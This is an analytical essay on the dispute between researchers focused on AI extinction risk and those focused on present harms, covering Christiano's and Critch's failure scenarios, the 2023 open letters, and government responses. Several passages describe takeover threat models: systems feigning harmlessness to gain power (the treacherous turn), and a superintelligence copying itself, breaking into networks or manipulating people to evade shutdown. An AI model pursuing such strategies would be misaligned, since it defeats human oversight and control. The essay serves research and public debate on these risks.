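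Careless testing could make matters worse. If people give more power to systems that seem harmless, seeming harmless becomes the best way for a system to gain power. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn, but with many systems across the economy instead of one in a laboratory. Overseers have to be cleverer than the systems they oversee to catch those that only seem harmless. Once people are no longer cleverer, they would need AI overseers, which are produced by the same kind of training.

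For years these systems would make themselves useful. Occasionally one would fail openly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. People would deal with these small failures, perhaps so well that no medium-sized disaster ever frightened governments into acting. Meanwhile, people would come to depend on automation so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed together. From then on, an influence-seeking system might gain more from a breakdown than from good behavior.

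The breakdown would probably begin with a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock would push a few automated systems into conditions unlike those of their training, and they would fail. Their failures would make conditions stranger for other systems, which would fail in turn, while frightened people made further mistakes. People could rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but this one would leave powerful systems with their own aims that people could no longer get rid of. Christiano also described a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order and nothing happens.

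Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a breakdown, and so would police one another. He pointed out that the world could not easily recover if every national leader staged a coup at once, but that this doesn't make it likely to happen. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI risk, replied that many Chinese military commanders had become warlords in the same period without especially strong coordination. Ngo then narrowed his objection. He thought systems with as much power as today's companies would find it hard to cause a catastrophe against opposition, but systems as powerful as countries would find it fairly easy. Their disagreement was therefore largely about how much power people would give AI systems.

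Another reader asked why AI should worsen a problem that every large organization already has, since a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI need not have this weakness. He was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong with machine learning, which tries many things and does more of what works. A later reader complained that the essay did not distinguish recoverable shocks from unrecoverable ones. This is a serious gap, because a shock is an existential catastrophe only if society cannot recover from it.

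### Critch's production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch went further in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), where he told several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person, company or machine is the cause.

The main story begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions. It works so well that managers let it run their staff directly, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing can trade faster with one another than with companies run by people. They form what Critch calls a *production web*, which needs nothing from outside. The workers leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap, which makes the companies hard to challenge in court, because US competition cases depend mainly on whether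 consumers are worse off. By the time people agree that the companies are not serving their long-term interests, everyone depends on them for basic needs and nobody can shut them down. The companies go on producing until they have used up or destroyed farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then retold the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow rich, so the stricter countries give way. He compared this to friends walking to a restaurant. Any of them can lead, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be easier than keeping one person away. In the production web, competition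 keeps everyone moving in the same direction, so correcting or closing one company would change little. Critch therefore wanted to reduce competitive pressure as well as improve each system's goals.

He applied the same reasoning to war. In his example, two countries each build an AI system to detect attacks and promise to retaliate with full force. A false alarm then sets off a war that kills everybody. Putting people in charge of retaliation doesn't help if they have orders to trust the alarm. A more reliable detector would make such a war less likely, and so would an agreement that made each side less dependent on threats.

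A critic of the production web asked why a company whose AI served its shareholders would not automate as fully and compete as well. If it could, competition alone would not displace people, because the winning companies would still be working for someone. Critch avoids this by giving the companies in his story the wrong goals. Training has shaped them to be productive, and nobody can tell what they are actually pursuing. Misalignment is therefore still part of the story, even though no single system is to blame. The objection is incomplete, though, because companies that faithfully served their shareholders could still ruin the air and water for everyone else.

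### How capable the systems have to be

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether Christiano's "whimper" scenario was a forecast or a description of the present. Companies already design websites to maximize clicks, and officials already work to meet targets. If today's harms were the start of the process Christiano described, people working on bias and surveillance would be working to prevent catastrophe without knowing it.

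But Christiano's and Critch's scenarios both depend on systems far more capable than any in use when they wrote. In Christiano's whimper, people can't repair the faults because they no longer understand the AI, whereas reporters could find the faults in COMPAS from the outside. The systems in his bang outwit their overseers, and those in Critch's production web run mines and factories without human help. A thousand more programs like COMPAS could do a great deal of harm, but they would not have these abilities.

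Carl Shulman, who also works on AI risk, objected that Christiano's wording led readers to imagine a future without robot armies. Christiano agreed that such armies were an important part of the bang, and that a robot takeover would come soon after the whimper, perhaps about a year later. He had focused on the quiet period because he saw it as the last chance to change the outcome. He later wrote that misaligned systems seeking power were the main way the whimper would become permanent.

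The nuclear example that Liu and colleagues share with Zwetsloot and Dafoe requires much less capable AI. Software that only sorts sensor data could make a country doubt that its submarines were safe. The example is good support for the idea that AI well short of superintelligence could contribute to a catastrophe. However, the deaths in that case would come from nuclear weapons, and a biased risk score isn't connected to anything comparably destructive.

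These models only partly support critics who call the real dangers mundane. The critics were right that films are a poor guide, and right to look at companies and institutions as well as machines. But they can't infer that an undramatic danger will stay manageable, or present the production web as a continuation of the harms they already study. The production web depends on highly capable AI, so anyone who thinks such AI is centuries away has as much reason to dismiss Critch's story as Bostrom's. Later work on accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment built on these models to examine how severe the effects of smaller harms and slower changes could become.

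### Attempts to retire "near-term" and "long-term"

During the same years, several researchers tried to settle the dispute between people working on AI's present harms and people working on its future ones. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the two groups *presentists* and *futurists* and tried to explain how each reached its view. Many futurists start from an ethical concern for everyone who might ever live, and come to AI because it could affect so many of them. Presentists start from the AI that exists and consider its effects on people. Baum noted the irony that believing all lives matter equally leads some people to fight racial bias in sentencing and others to neglect it in favor of the far larger number of people not yet born.

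Reputation was also a factor. Baum quotes the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who wrote that researchers avoided work on advanced future AI because they might "risk losing our respectability". To the extent that this was true, most researchers' silence about long-term danger was only weak evidence that they had examined it and found it small.

Baum thought the division between presentists and futurists mattered less than the one between *societalists*, who want AI to benefit society, and *intellectualists*, who want to build it for its own sake. Societalists in both camps could work together to persuade more AI researchers to care about society, find technical methods that would make any AI more beneficial, and improve policy. In practice, he expected them often to emphasize near-term AI, because researchers and officials were more interested in it. This is sensible where one project serves both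 camps, but it doesn't help a funder who has to choose between checking risk scores for bias and studying the treacherous turn.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made a related case in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They argued that people concerned with the long term should pay attention to present problems, because the policies and partnerships that form around those problems could shape what happens later. People concerned with the present could also use the forecasting done by those concerned with the long term. A separate paper, *Bridging the gap*, applied the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, a civil-rights lawyer and someone who fears superintelligence could both support outside testing of AI systems.

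Prunkl and Whittlestone preferred to split the labels "near-term" and "long-term" into four scales, including how advanced the AI is and how extreme its effects are. Each scale is a matter of degree, and a problem can be high on one and low on another. COMPAS was existing technology with immediate, well-documented effects, but programs like it could also have a very long-term effect if they entrenched inequality so deeply that nobody could undo it. Christiano's whimper scenario involves advanced AI and is both speculative and extreme.

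Separating the scales shows what people are really disagreeing about. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought Etzioni and Bostrom differed less about dates than about how important and feasible it was to work on the danger already. They also thought the tension between focusing on problems that are more certain and problems that are more extreme might be a central cause of the split. Separating the scales doesn't remove that tension, but it lets people look for problems that are both fairly well understood and high-stakes.

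### The case for keeping the Terminator

By 2022 many people who worked on AI risk routinely told journalists that it was nothing like *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which a military computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity. When the journalist Matthew Yglesias raised the comparison in a 2021 podcast, his guest Kelsey Piper, who had written about AI risk, replied that stories about robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged the field.

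A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug (2022), defended comparing AI risk to the Terminator films in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*. In the first film, Skynet attacks people because it sees them all as a threat, not because it hates them. In the second, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it fights back. Bostrom's paperclip machine would have the same reason to attack. The films and the real worry also share two premises, that AI may become more powerful than people and that it may not share their goals. According to skluug, someone who denies any resemblance and then describes machines killing everybody will seem confused or evasive.

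skluug conceded that the time travel was silly and that the film shows a fairly even fight, which a superintelligence would not allow. A reply excerpted in *Followup on Terminator* raised a practical objection. Engineers and policy specialists were already skeptical, and might conclude that people feared AI because they had seen it in a film. Liu and colleagues had gone so far as to list the public's habit of dismissing disaster scenarios, which they labeled "Terminator headlines", among humanity's vulnerabilities. These are reasons for choosing words carefully, but they have no bearing on whether the comparison is accurate.

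Yglesias (2022), in *The case for Terminator analogies*, argued that the useful part of the Terminator story happens offscreen, when Skynet launches the missiles. A computer doesn't need a body to fire a missile, so he criticized a BBC article that had reassured readers partly by noting how far AI was from being able to control a body. He also pointed to the third film, which closely fits the structural view. The heroes have destroyed the research behind Skynet, but this only delays it, because rival militaries still have every reason to build such a system.

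Whether the comparison holds depends on the catastrophe. The production web has no counterpart to Skynet. The journalist Dylan Matthews drew on Christiano's essay for a Vox article titled "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier", but he took "influence" to mean persuading people. Christiano replied that he had meant power of every kind, with control of the military as a central example, and that "Part II really is more like Terminator".

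## 2023: the pause letter, the extinction statement and the charge of distraction

The argument over Terminator comparisons had mostly involved people who already followed the subject. In November 2022 OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and millions of people tried an AI system for themselves. Two public appeals the following spring put talk of catastrophe on front pages. Within months, the reply that AI's real dangers are ordinary had become a standard position in the press and universities.

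### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale dangers from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not stop, the signatories wanted governments to make them. They also asked for outside audits, liability for damage that AI causes, and watermarks to tell synthetic media from real, all of which would have suited people worried about present harms. But the letter also asked whether to build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". More than 31,000 people signed it.

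The first work in the letter's references was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper whose title likens language models to parrots because they string together likely words without reference to their meaning. The letter displeased Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, and her co-authors on the paper. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that citing people did not mean they endorsed the letter, and that short-term and long-term risks should both be taken seriously.

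Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major answered in a joint statement. They agreed with some of the letter's requests, including watermarks, but called these "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype" (quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They also objected to how the letter assigned responsibility. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the summary on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, says the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". A regulator can fine a company but not a digital mind, and people who think of AI as a creature may forget to ask who installed it. This objection is stronger than the complaint about attention, because it would hold even if newspapers covered both subjects.

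Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the letter also cited, objected for another reason. She had argued that present-day AI could distort decisions about climate change and nuclear war, and told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks". Her view is closer to Liu and colleagues' idea of boring apocalypses than to the claim that the dangers are small.

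The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied to the pause letter in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, with *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, safety and the effect on work were among the main risks, but thought the letter focused on the wrong version of each.

| | Danger in the letter | Harm that Narayanan and Kapoor put in its place |
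|---|---|---|
| **Misinformation** | Machines flood the internet with propaganda | People trust wrong answers; the news site CNET found errors in 41 of 77 machine-drafted articles |
| **Work** | AI takes over every job | Companies use artists' work without paying, and workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT earned under $2 an hour |
| **Safety** | Nonhuman minds take control of civilization | Attackers trick chatbots into leaking confidential data |

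Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that a pause would have done nothing about the right-hand column, because the models involved were already in use. They also expected new dangers to come less from bigger models than from connecting models to other software. Such connections have since proved very important in agents, though the models have also become far more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against containment is weaker. They noted that a model about as good as GPT-3 could run on a 2020 laptop, so nobody could recall it, but the letter concerned only models beyond GPT-4, which few companies could then afford to train.

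Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that "sci-fi worries" had diverted resources from real risks, but gave no figures. In a tweet that Techdirt quoted, Narayanan called these worries "valid long-term concerns" but said people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms.

### The extinction statement and Nature's editorial

In May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of today's AI, announced that he was leaving Google to speak freely about the dangers. Mittelstadt and Wachter responded in *No need to wait for the future*, a comment published by the University of Oxford. They wrote that people should recognize "when sci-fi is dressed up as science", doubted that machines were on a path to surpassing human intelligence, and named bias, misinformation and data centers' use of water as the real problems.

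On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, put the number of signatories at more than 350. They included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Kasirzadeh, whose definition of existential risk covers more than extinction, signed too.

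The organizers kept the statement short because they wanted to make the most severe risks easier to talk about. It doesn't explain how extinction would happen or how to prevent it. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that the world was also dealing with immediate risks such as misinformation, but the only AI risk mentioned in the sentence that newspapers printed was extinction.

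Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, which put a dilemma to the signatories. The executives among them should shut down their data centers if they thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If signatories thought the danger awaited some scientific advance that nobody could foresee, then other AI risks were more urgent. The dilemma leaves out the view, held by many signatories, that dangerous systems might be ten or twenty years away and that preparing for them would take about as long. Lazar and colleagues made a stronger point when they asked why anyone should trust society to handle future AI if it would not do the hard work of handling present AI.

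The argument soon spread widely. On June 21 the Spanish research institute ELLIS Alicante published *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks* (2023). About a week later the journal Nature ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors thought that the prospect of an all-powerful machine drives countries to compete for it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also thought that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. They quoted Amba Kak, the director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, as saying that letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation".

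Neither reason bears on how likely extinction is. The one about competition is also more than a charge of distraction, because the editors were worried about war. They pointed to an arms race in military AI that was already under way and might end in "doomsday, perhaps", though not the sort that people were discussing. If they were right, talk of extinction was making a different catastrophe more likely. But fear of a powerful technology can also lead governments to restrain it. Fear of nuclear weapons produced both an arms race and treaties to limit it, and the editorial doesn't show which response AI would get. The obvious remedy for the other complaint, about who dominates the discussion, is to invite more people, and they might still want to talk about extinction.

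Brauner and Chan, who had volunteered to help write the extinction statement and collect signatures, answered the charge of distraction in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023). They wrote that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry. They also argued that present and future harms share causes. One American health system gave Black patients less care than they needed because its software used past spending as a stand-in for need, and hospitals had spent less on them. Christiano's slow catastrophe begins with similar stand-ins. Outside audits, public oversight of computing power and human control of critical decisions would therefore help with both kinds of harm, though they conceded that work on the two sometimes differs.

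The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly replied directly to the journal in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). Besides pointing out that people can worry about two things at once, they argued from how much harm a mistake could do. Emergency rooms test many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending one heart patient home is so much worse than doing an unnecessary test. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. Price and Connelly proposed this rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species, and thought that nobody had come close to showing that the risk was so low.

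They were right that the editorial offered no evidence for ignoring the danger. But emergency rooms can tolerate false alarms because a heart test is cheap and harmless. A long halt to AI research might delay medicines and would be hard to enforce. The harm that could come from missing a danger justifies looking hard for it, and can justify precautions with small downsides, but precautions with large downsides need a better estimate of the risk.

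### The case for people already harmed

Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at Gebru's institute, wrote *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* for Scientific American, which printed it in February 2024 as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that cheats workers out of wages. They also described the contractors who label disturbing material so that chatbots won't produce it, work they often find traumatic.

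The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams shows why such cases have a strong claim to officials' attention. In January 2020, Detroit police handcuffed him outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Face-recognition software had matched a frame of security video with his old driver's license photo. Police then showed his picture to a security contractor, who picked him out despite having seen only the video, not the theft. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case. He sued, and in a June 2024 settlement the Detroit police agreed not to arrest people based solely on a face-recognition match.

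This harm can be recognized without a forecast because the victim is known by name, can describe what happened to him, and can ask a court to put it right. The police could also have prevented it easily by finding other evidence first. Such harms can also affect far more people than a single arrest does. Brauner and Chan cite the Dutch tax authority, which used AI risk profiles and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, pushing them into poverty.

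The people who suffer these harms rarely help decide which dangers matter. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker makes this point in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*. She said most people in the technology industry need not worry that a biased program will refuse them a loan or parole. Her paper cited an analysis showing that industry authors had produced 71% more AI ethics publications than academics between 2014 and 2022. In 2016, Crawford had made a similar observation about affluent white men, and by 2023 some of the people she had in mind were advising heads of government.

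In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) found that calls for the other camp to be quiet came overwhelmingly from researchers concerned with present harms. He had expected them from both sides. Häggström, a mathematician, belongs mostly to the safety camp, but his observation is plausible. People who had warned about biased software for years saw latecomers with a more frightening story get attention at once, which helps to explain the bitterness of the dispute.

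Bender and Hanna claim more than Williams's case supports. They call present harms "the real threat" and the risk of extinction a fantasy, partly because they think language models cannot reason and resemble "enormous Magic 8 Balls". That description is no longer tenable, because AI systems now do original mathematics. But the argument for protecting people like Williams never depended on it, since he would have had the same complaint against a highly intelligent machine.

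Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, called bias and deepfakes big problems but "hardly cataclysmic" in Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think*. He argued that humanity would survive AI but be diminished by it, and he used "existential" in the philosophers' sense, for what concerns the meaning of a human life. People learn to judge whom to hire or lend money to through practice, he argued, so they will get worse at it as software does it for them. He also thought that recommendation programs left less room for finding a book or a friend by chance, and that chatbots were putting an end to the writing assignments that teach students to think.

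Eisikovits's claim that skills fade without practice is plausible, although his article doesn't measure how far they have faded. He ruled out anything worse partly because he thought AI was far from being able to choose and plan the intermediate steps toward a goal, but agents now do this routinely. He ended with T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper, which Christiano had also used. Eisikovits assumed that the loss of skills would stop well short of Christiano's slow catastrophe, but didn't explain what would stop it.

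### The argument from human failings

Some critics accept that AI could do terrible damage but deny that this calls for special work on superintelligence. In their view the real cause would be people. Lazar and colleagues gave a version of this when they wrote that anything a rogue AI might do, a "rogue human" with AI's help could do much sooner. Swoboda and colleagues collected similar remarks from the press and set out the reasoning behind them. In outline, it runs:

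1. AI can pose an existential risk only if people fail in some way.
2. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the risk.
3. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. So scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover need few resources of their own.

"Failings" here includes ignorance and forgetfulness as well as greed, in organizations as well as individuals. A designer may not foresee how people will use a system, a user may trust it too much, and a regulator may favor one group over another.

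Swoboda and colleagues doubt that failings are always necessary. Several research groups, each behaving sensibly, might publish results that are dangerous only in combination. A defender can answer that combining them carelessly is also a failing. But if every bad outcome counts as someone's failing, the opening premise is true by definition and gives no guidance about what to fix. To make the premise useful, a defender has to specify which failings matter, and identifying them may require studying the takeover scenarios that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

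A cause can also be necessary without being the best one to work on. Fires need oxygen, but fire departments don't try to remove it from houses. People have long been greedy and careless, and Swoboda and colleagues note that humanity may be unable to overcome its limitations well enough to manage a very capable AI. They add that it may get only one attempt. Ordinary safety work depends on learning from accidents, as Detroit did from Williams's arrest, and that would be impossible after human extinction.

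A defender of the argument can give up the conclusion that takeover scenarios should get few resources and still keep much of the rest. Better accountability would help with present harms and with many larger ones. When Uber's engineers switched off the emergency brake, for example, their failing was ordinary, and a company under the same pressures could disable a safeguard on a much more dangerous system. A government that has done nothing about such pressures can reasonably start with them.

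The threat of a rogue human gives less support to the view that AI's dangers are mundane. Swoboda and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery AI system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than those already known. A person who used AI to make a new disease would not need superintelligence, but the result could still be a catastrophe. Rules about hiring software or face recognition would not prevent it. That would take specific measures, such as checks on companies that make DNA to order.

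### The argument from checkpoints

In July 2023 Richards, Google vice president Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that people would have many chances to stop a superintelligence before it could kill them. They wrote that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting it or altering its environment, not by being more intelligent. Plants, for example, helped to cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian period by changing the atmosphere, though many of the species that died out were presumably more intelligent than plants.

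They argued that AI could do none of these by itself. People supply its electricity and chips, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep them alive, much as people need plants for oxygen. It could do without people only if machines ran every mine, shipping route, power station and chip factory, and "data centers do not build themselves". It could kill on a large scale only if it controlled suitable weapons. Each step toward such a world would give people a warning and a chance to intervene.

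Richards and colleagues accepted research on extinction but objected to making it a global priority, because governments can pass only so many laws and people can attend to only so many things. They compared it with an asteroid strike, a known danger on which the world spends relatively little. The comparison fits their conclusion, since NASA has found most of the large asteroids that pass near Earth, and in 2022 tested a way to deflect one, without making asteroids a top priority. But astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead, which nobody can do for AI.

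Swoboda and colleagues reduce the argument to two main premises: a dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints, and people could intervene at each. They count five:

- whether to build a superintelligence;
- whether to give up control of the resources it needs;
- whether to automate the whole economy;
- whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction;
- whether to switch it off.

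The psychologist Steven Pinker had advised anyone worried about a doomsday computer, "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, had asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. By 2023 Schmidt was warning of an existential risk, though mainly from people misusing AI.

Four of the five checkpoints come after someone has built the superintelligence, and Swoboda and colleagues think these would probably fail. Such a system could make money by trading, break into military networks, and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. If power grids and banks had come to depend on it, switching it off might do enormous damage. Häggström points out that it would not need robots if it could persuade or trick people into doing the physical work. Richards and colleagues had foreseen this and proposed training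 people to resist manipulation, as companies now train staff to resist phishing emails. That might work against a talented swindler, but it is a weak defense against a system far better at persuasion than any person.

The decision whether to build is a more promising checkpoint, but it requires people to recognize a dangerous system in advance and then cooperate. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they understand little of how it works inside. The pause letter was an attempt to use a checkpoint, and no leading laboratory paused. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the institute that published the letter, but the laboratories' refusal is a matter of record.

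The number of checkpoints is less reassuring if they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of five checkpoints has an even chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3%. But if one cause, such as a race between two countries, would make them all fail together, the chance stays close to 50%. Even if people can prevent a catastrophe, they may not do so. A checkpoint needs someone to watch it and the authority to act, so the argument better supports putting people to work on the danger than leaving it alone.

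A defender's best reply is that Swoboda and colleagues assume an opponent that is superior at everything. Real systems may be dangerous but clumsy for a long time, when people could catch them doing harm and their physical dependence on human workers would matter a lot.

By late 2026, AI's dependence on people looks like the strongest of the checkpoints. People still run the mines, power stations and chip factories, and robots have improved much more slowly than software. The position on weapons is mixed. In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Richards and colleagues had also wanted everyone to sound the alarm if governments built autonomous weapons capable of mass destruction, and the military race that Nature's editors described in 2023 was a step towards building them.

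The off switch looks less dependable than it did when Schmidt recommended it, because agents now often work unsupervised and some have acted against their operators' wishes.

More people now want a deliberate decision about whether to build superintelligence, but there is less time to make it. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement, since signed by more than 134,000 people, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. A year later the heads of several AI companies asked for a slowdown themselves, but the systems they would have to hold back are far more capable, and worth far more money, than the ones they declined to pause in 2023.

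## 2023 to 2025: governments weigh present harms against catastrophe

By the autumn of 2023 governments had to decide which AI dangers to spend money and legislative time on. Officials in London, Sacramento, Paris and Brussels heard the claim that the real dangers are ordinary ones. Many repeated it, but they were slower to act on those dangers.

### Bletchley Park

On November 1 and 2, 2023, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It focused on the risks of people misusing or losing control of *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models. Delegates from 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such models. It also listed bias and privacy among the problems to address, but more briefly. AI Fringe, a series of events held around the country in the same weeks,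 tried to widen the discussion beyond frontier safety.

*AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) summarizes and quotes an open letter that more than 100 organizations and experts sent Sunak two days before the summit. The signatories included Amnesty International and trade union confederations with tens of millions of members. They wrote that software was already getting people fired and assessing loan applicants by their postcodes. They complained that the summit concentrated on "remote" risks from systems built by "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules".

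Their complaint about the guest list is valid whatever one thinks of the risk of extinction, because workers dismissed by software know things about it that its makers may not. Their claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is harder to defend. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, which helped to organize the letter, said that British public bodies were themselves using automated decisions that exposed people to error and bias "on a massive scale". If so, ministers could have corrected their own software without a summit or a new law, and it is hard to blame talk of extinction for their failure to do so.

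Kamala Harris, then US vice president, gave the best-known reply at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons were "profound" threats. She then described an elderly man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and about the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased face recognition. She wanted governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk".

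Harris was using "existential" in two senses. Losing health insurance can ruin or even end a man's life, but it doesn't threaten the survival of humanity, and using one word for both doesn't help officials compare them. Her policies were more useful. She announced a US AI Safety Institute to set standards for testing models, and said that developers would have to show the government the results of their safety tests. She also announced that ten philanthropies had committed $200 million to aims such as protecting workers and preventing discrimination. She added present harms to the agenda without asking anybody to drop the larger ones. RNZ (2023) reported that British officials denied any concern about the speech and said they wanted more voices in the debate.

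### The House of Lords report

Three months later the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, told the government that it had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". The committee's report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), drew on 41 expert witnesses and more than 900 pages of written evidence. It distinguished *catastrophic* risks, such as an attack that kills more than 1,000 people, from *existential* ones, which threaten human life globally.

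The committee thought a catastrophe unlikely within three years but did not rule one out, and noted that the government had no agreed warning signs. It called for mandatory safety tests on the riskiest models, because relying on voluntary promises from a few companies "would be naïve". But it considered fears of existential risk "exaggerated" and said they "must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion* (2024), a short summary for the public, condensed this to "A robot apocalypse is not likely."

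The committee had little evidence that existential worries drew effort away from more immediate risks. It cited one witness's oral evidence and a written submission from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies and was co-founded by Marc Andreessen. The firm's financial interest doesn't make the point false, but the committee might have looked for a more disinterested source, since it warned ministers elsewhere in the report about "regulatory capture by vested interests".

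It was also surprisingly confident about dates, judging it "almost certain" that no existential risk would materialize within three years and "highly likely" that none would within ten. Yet it also found that there were no warning indicators for a rapid and uncontrollable growth in capabilities. Without known warning signs, a ten-year forecast needs other support. Part of that support was Stuart Russell's evidence that existing systems couldn't make and carry out long-term plans, though he had added that he could not say with any certainty that fixing such shortcomings would take more than 20 years. Companies now sell agents that work through long tasks unaided, so that reason for confidence has already weakened.

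The committee used "rebalance" to mean both faster action on near-term risks such as cybercrime, disinformation and discrimination, and more support for British AI businesses, including computing power and help for university start-ups. The heading in its summary is "Rebalance strategy towards opportunity". A minister could follow the advice about business, ignore the advice about discrimination, and still claim to have moved on from catastrophic risks.

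### California's vetoed bill

In California the argument was about a binding law. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, or individual steps of arithmetic. It also covered some expensive modifications of such models. Its purpose was to prevent "critical harm", which included:

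- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from an AI system that acts with little supervision and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build the means to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included tests for critical harm. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess the danger and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not have released the model. From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked each developer every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

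Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and her party's senior member on the House science committee, objected to the bill in a letter of August 7, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She called it "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and said it neglected "demonstrable" ones such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. The San Francisco Chronicle (2024) reported that other members of Congress made a similar complaint in a joint letter.

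Lofgren was right that SB 1047 did little for someone refused a loan by biased software, but she asked the legislature to set the bill aside, not to add protections for such people. Much of her letter was about tests that did not exist yet, companies that might leave California, and developers who might stop publishing their models for others to use. These objections would have applied even if AI had never harmed anyone.

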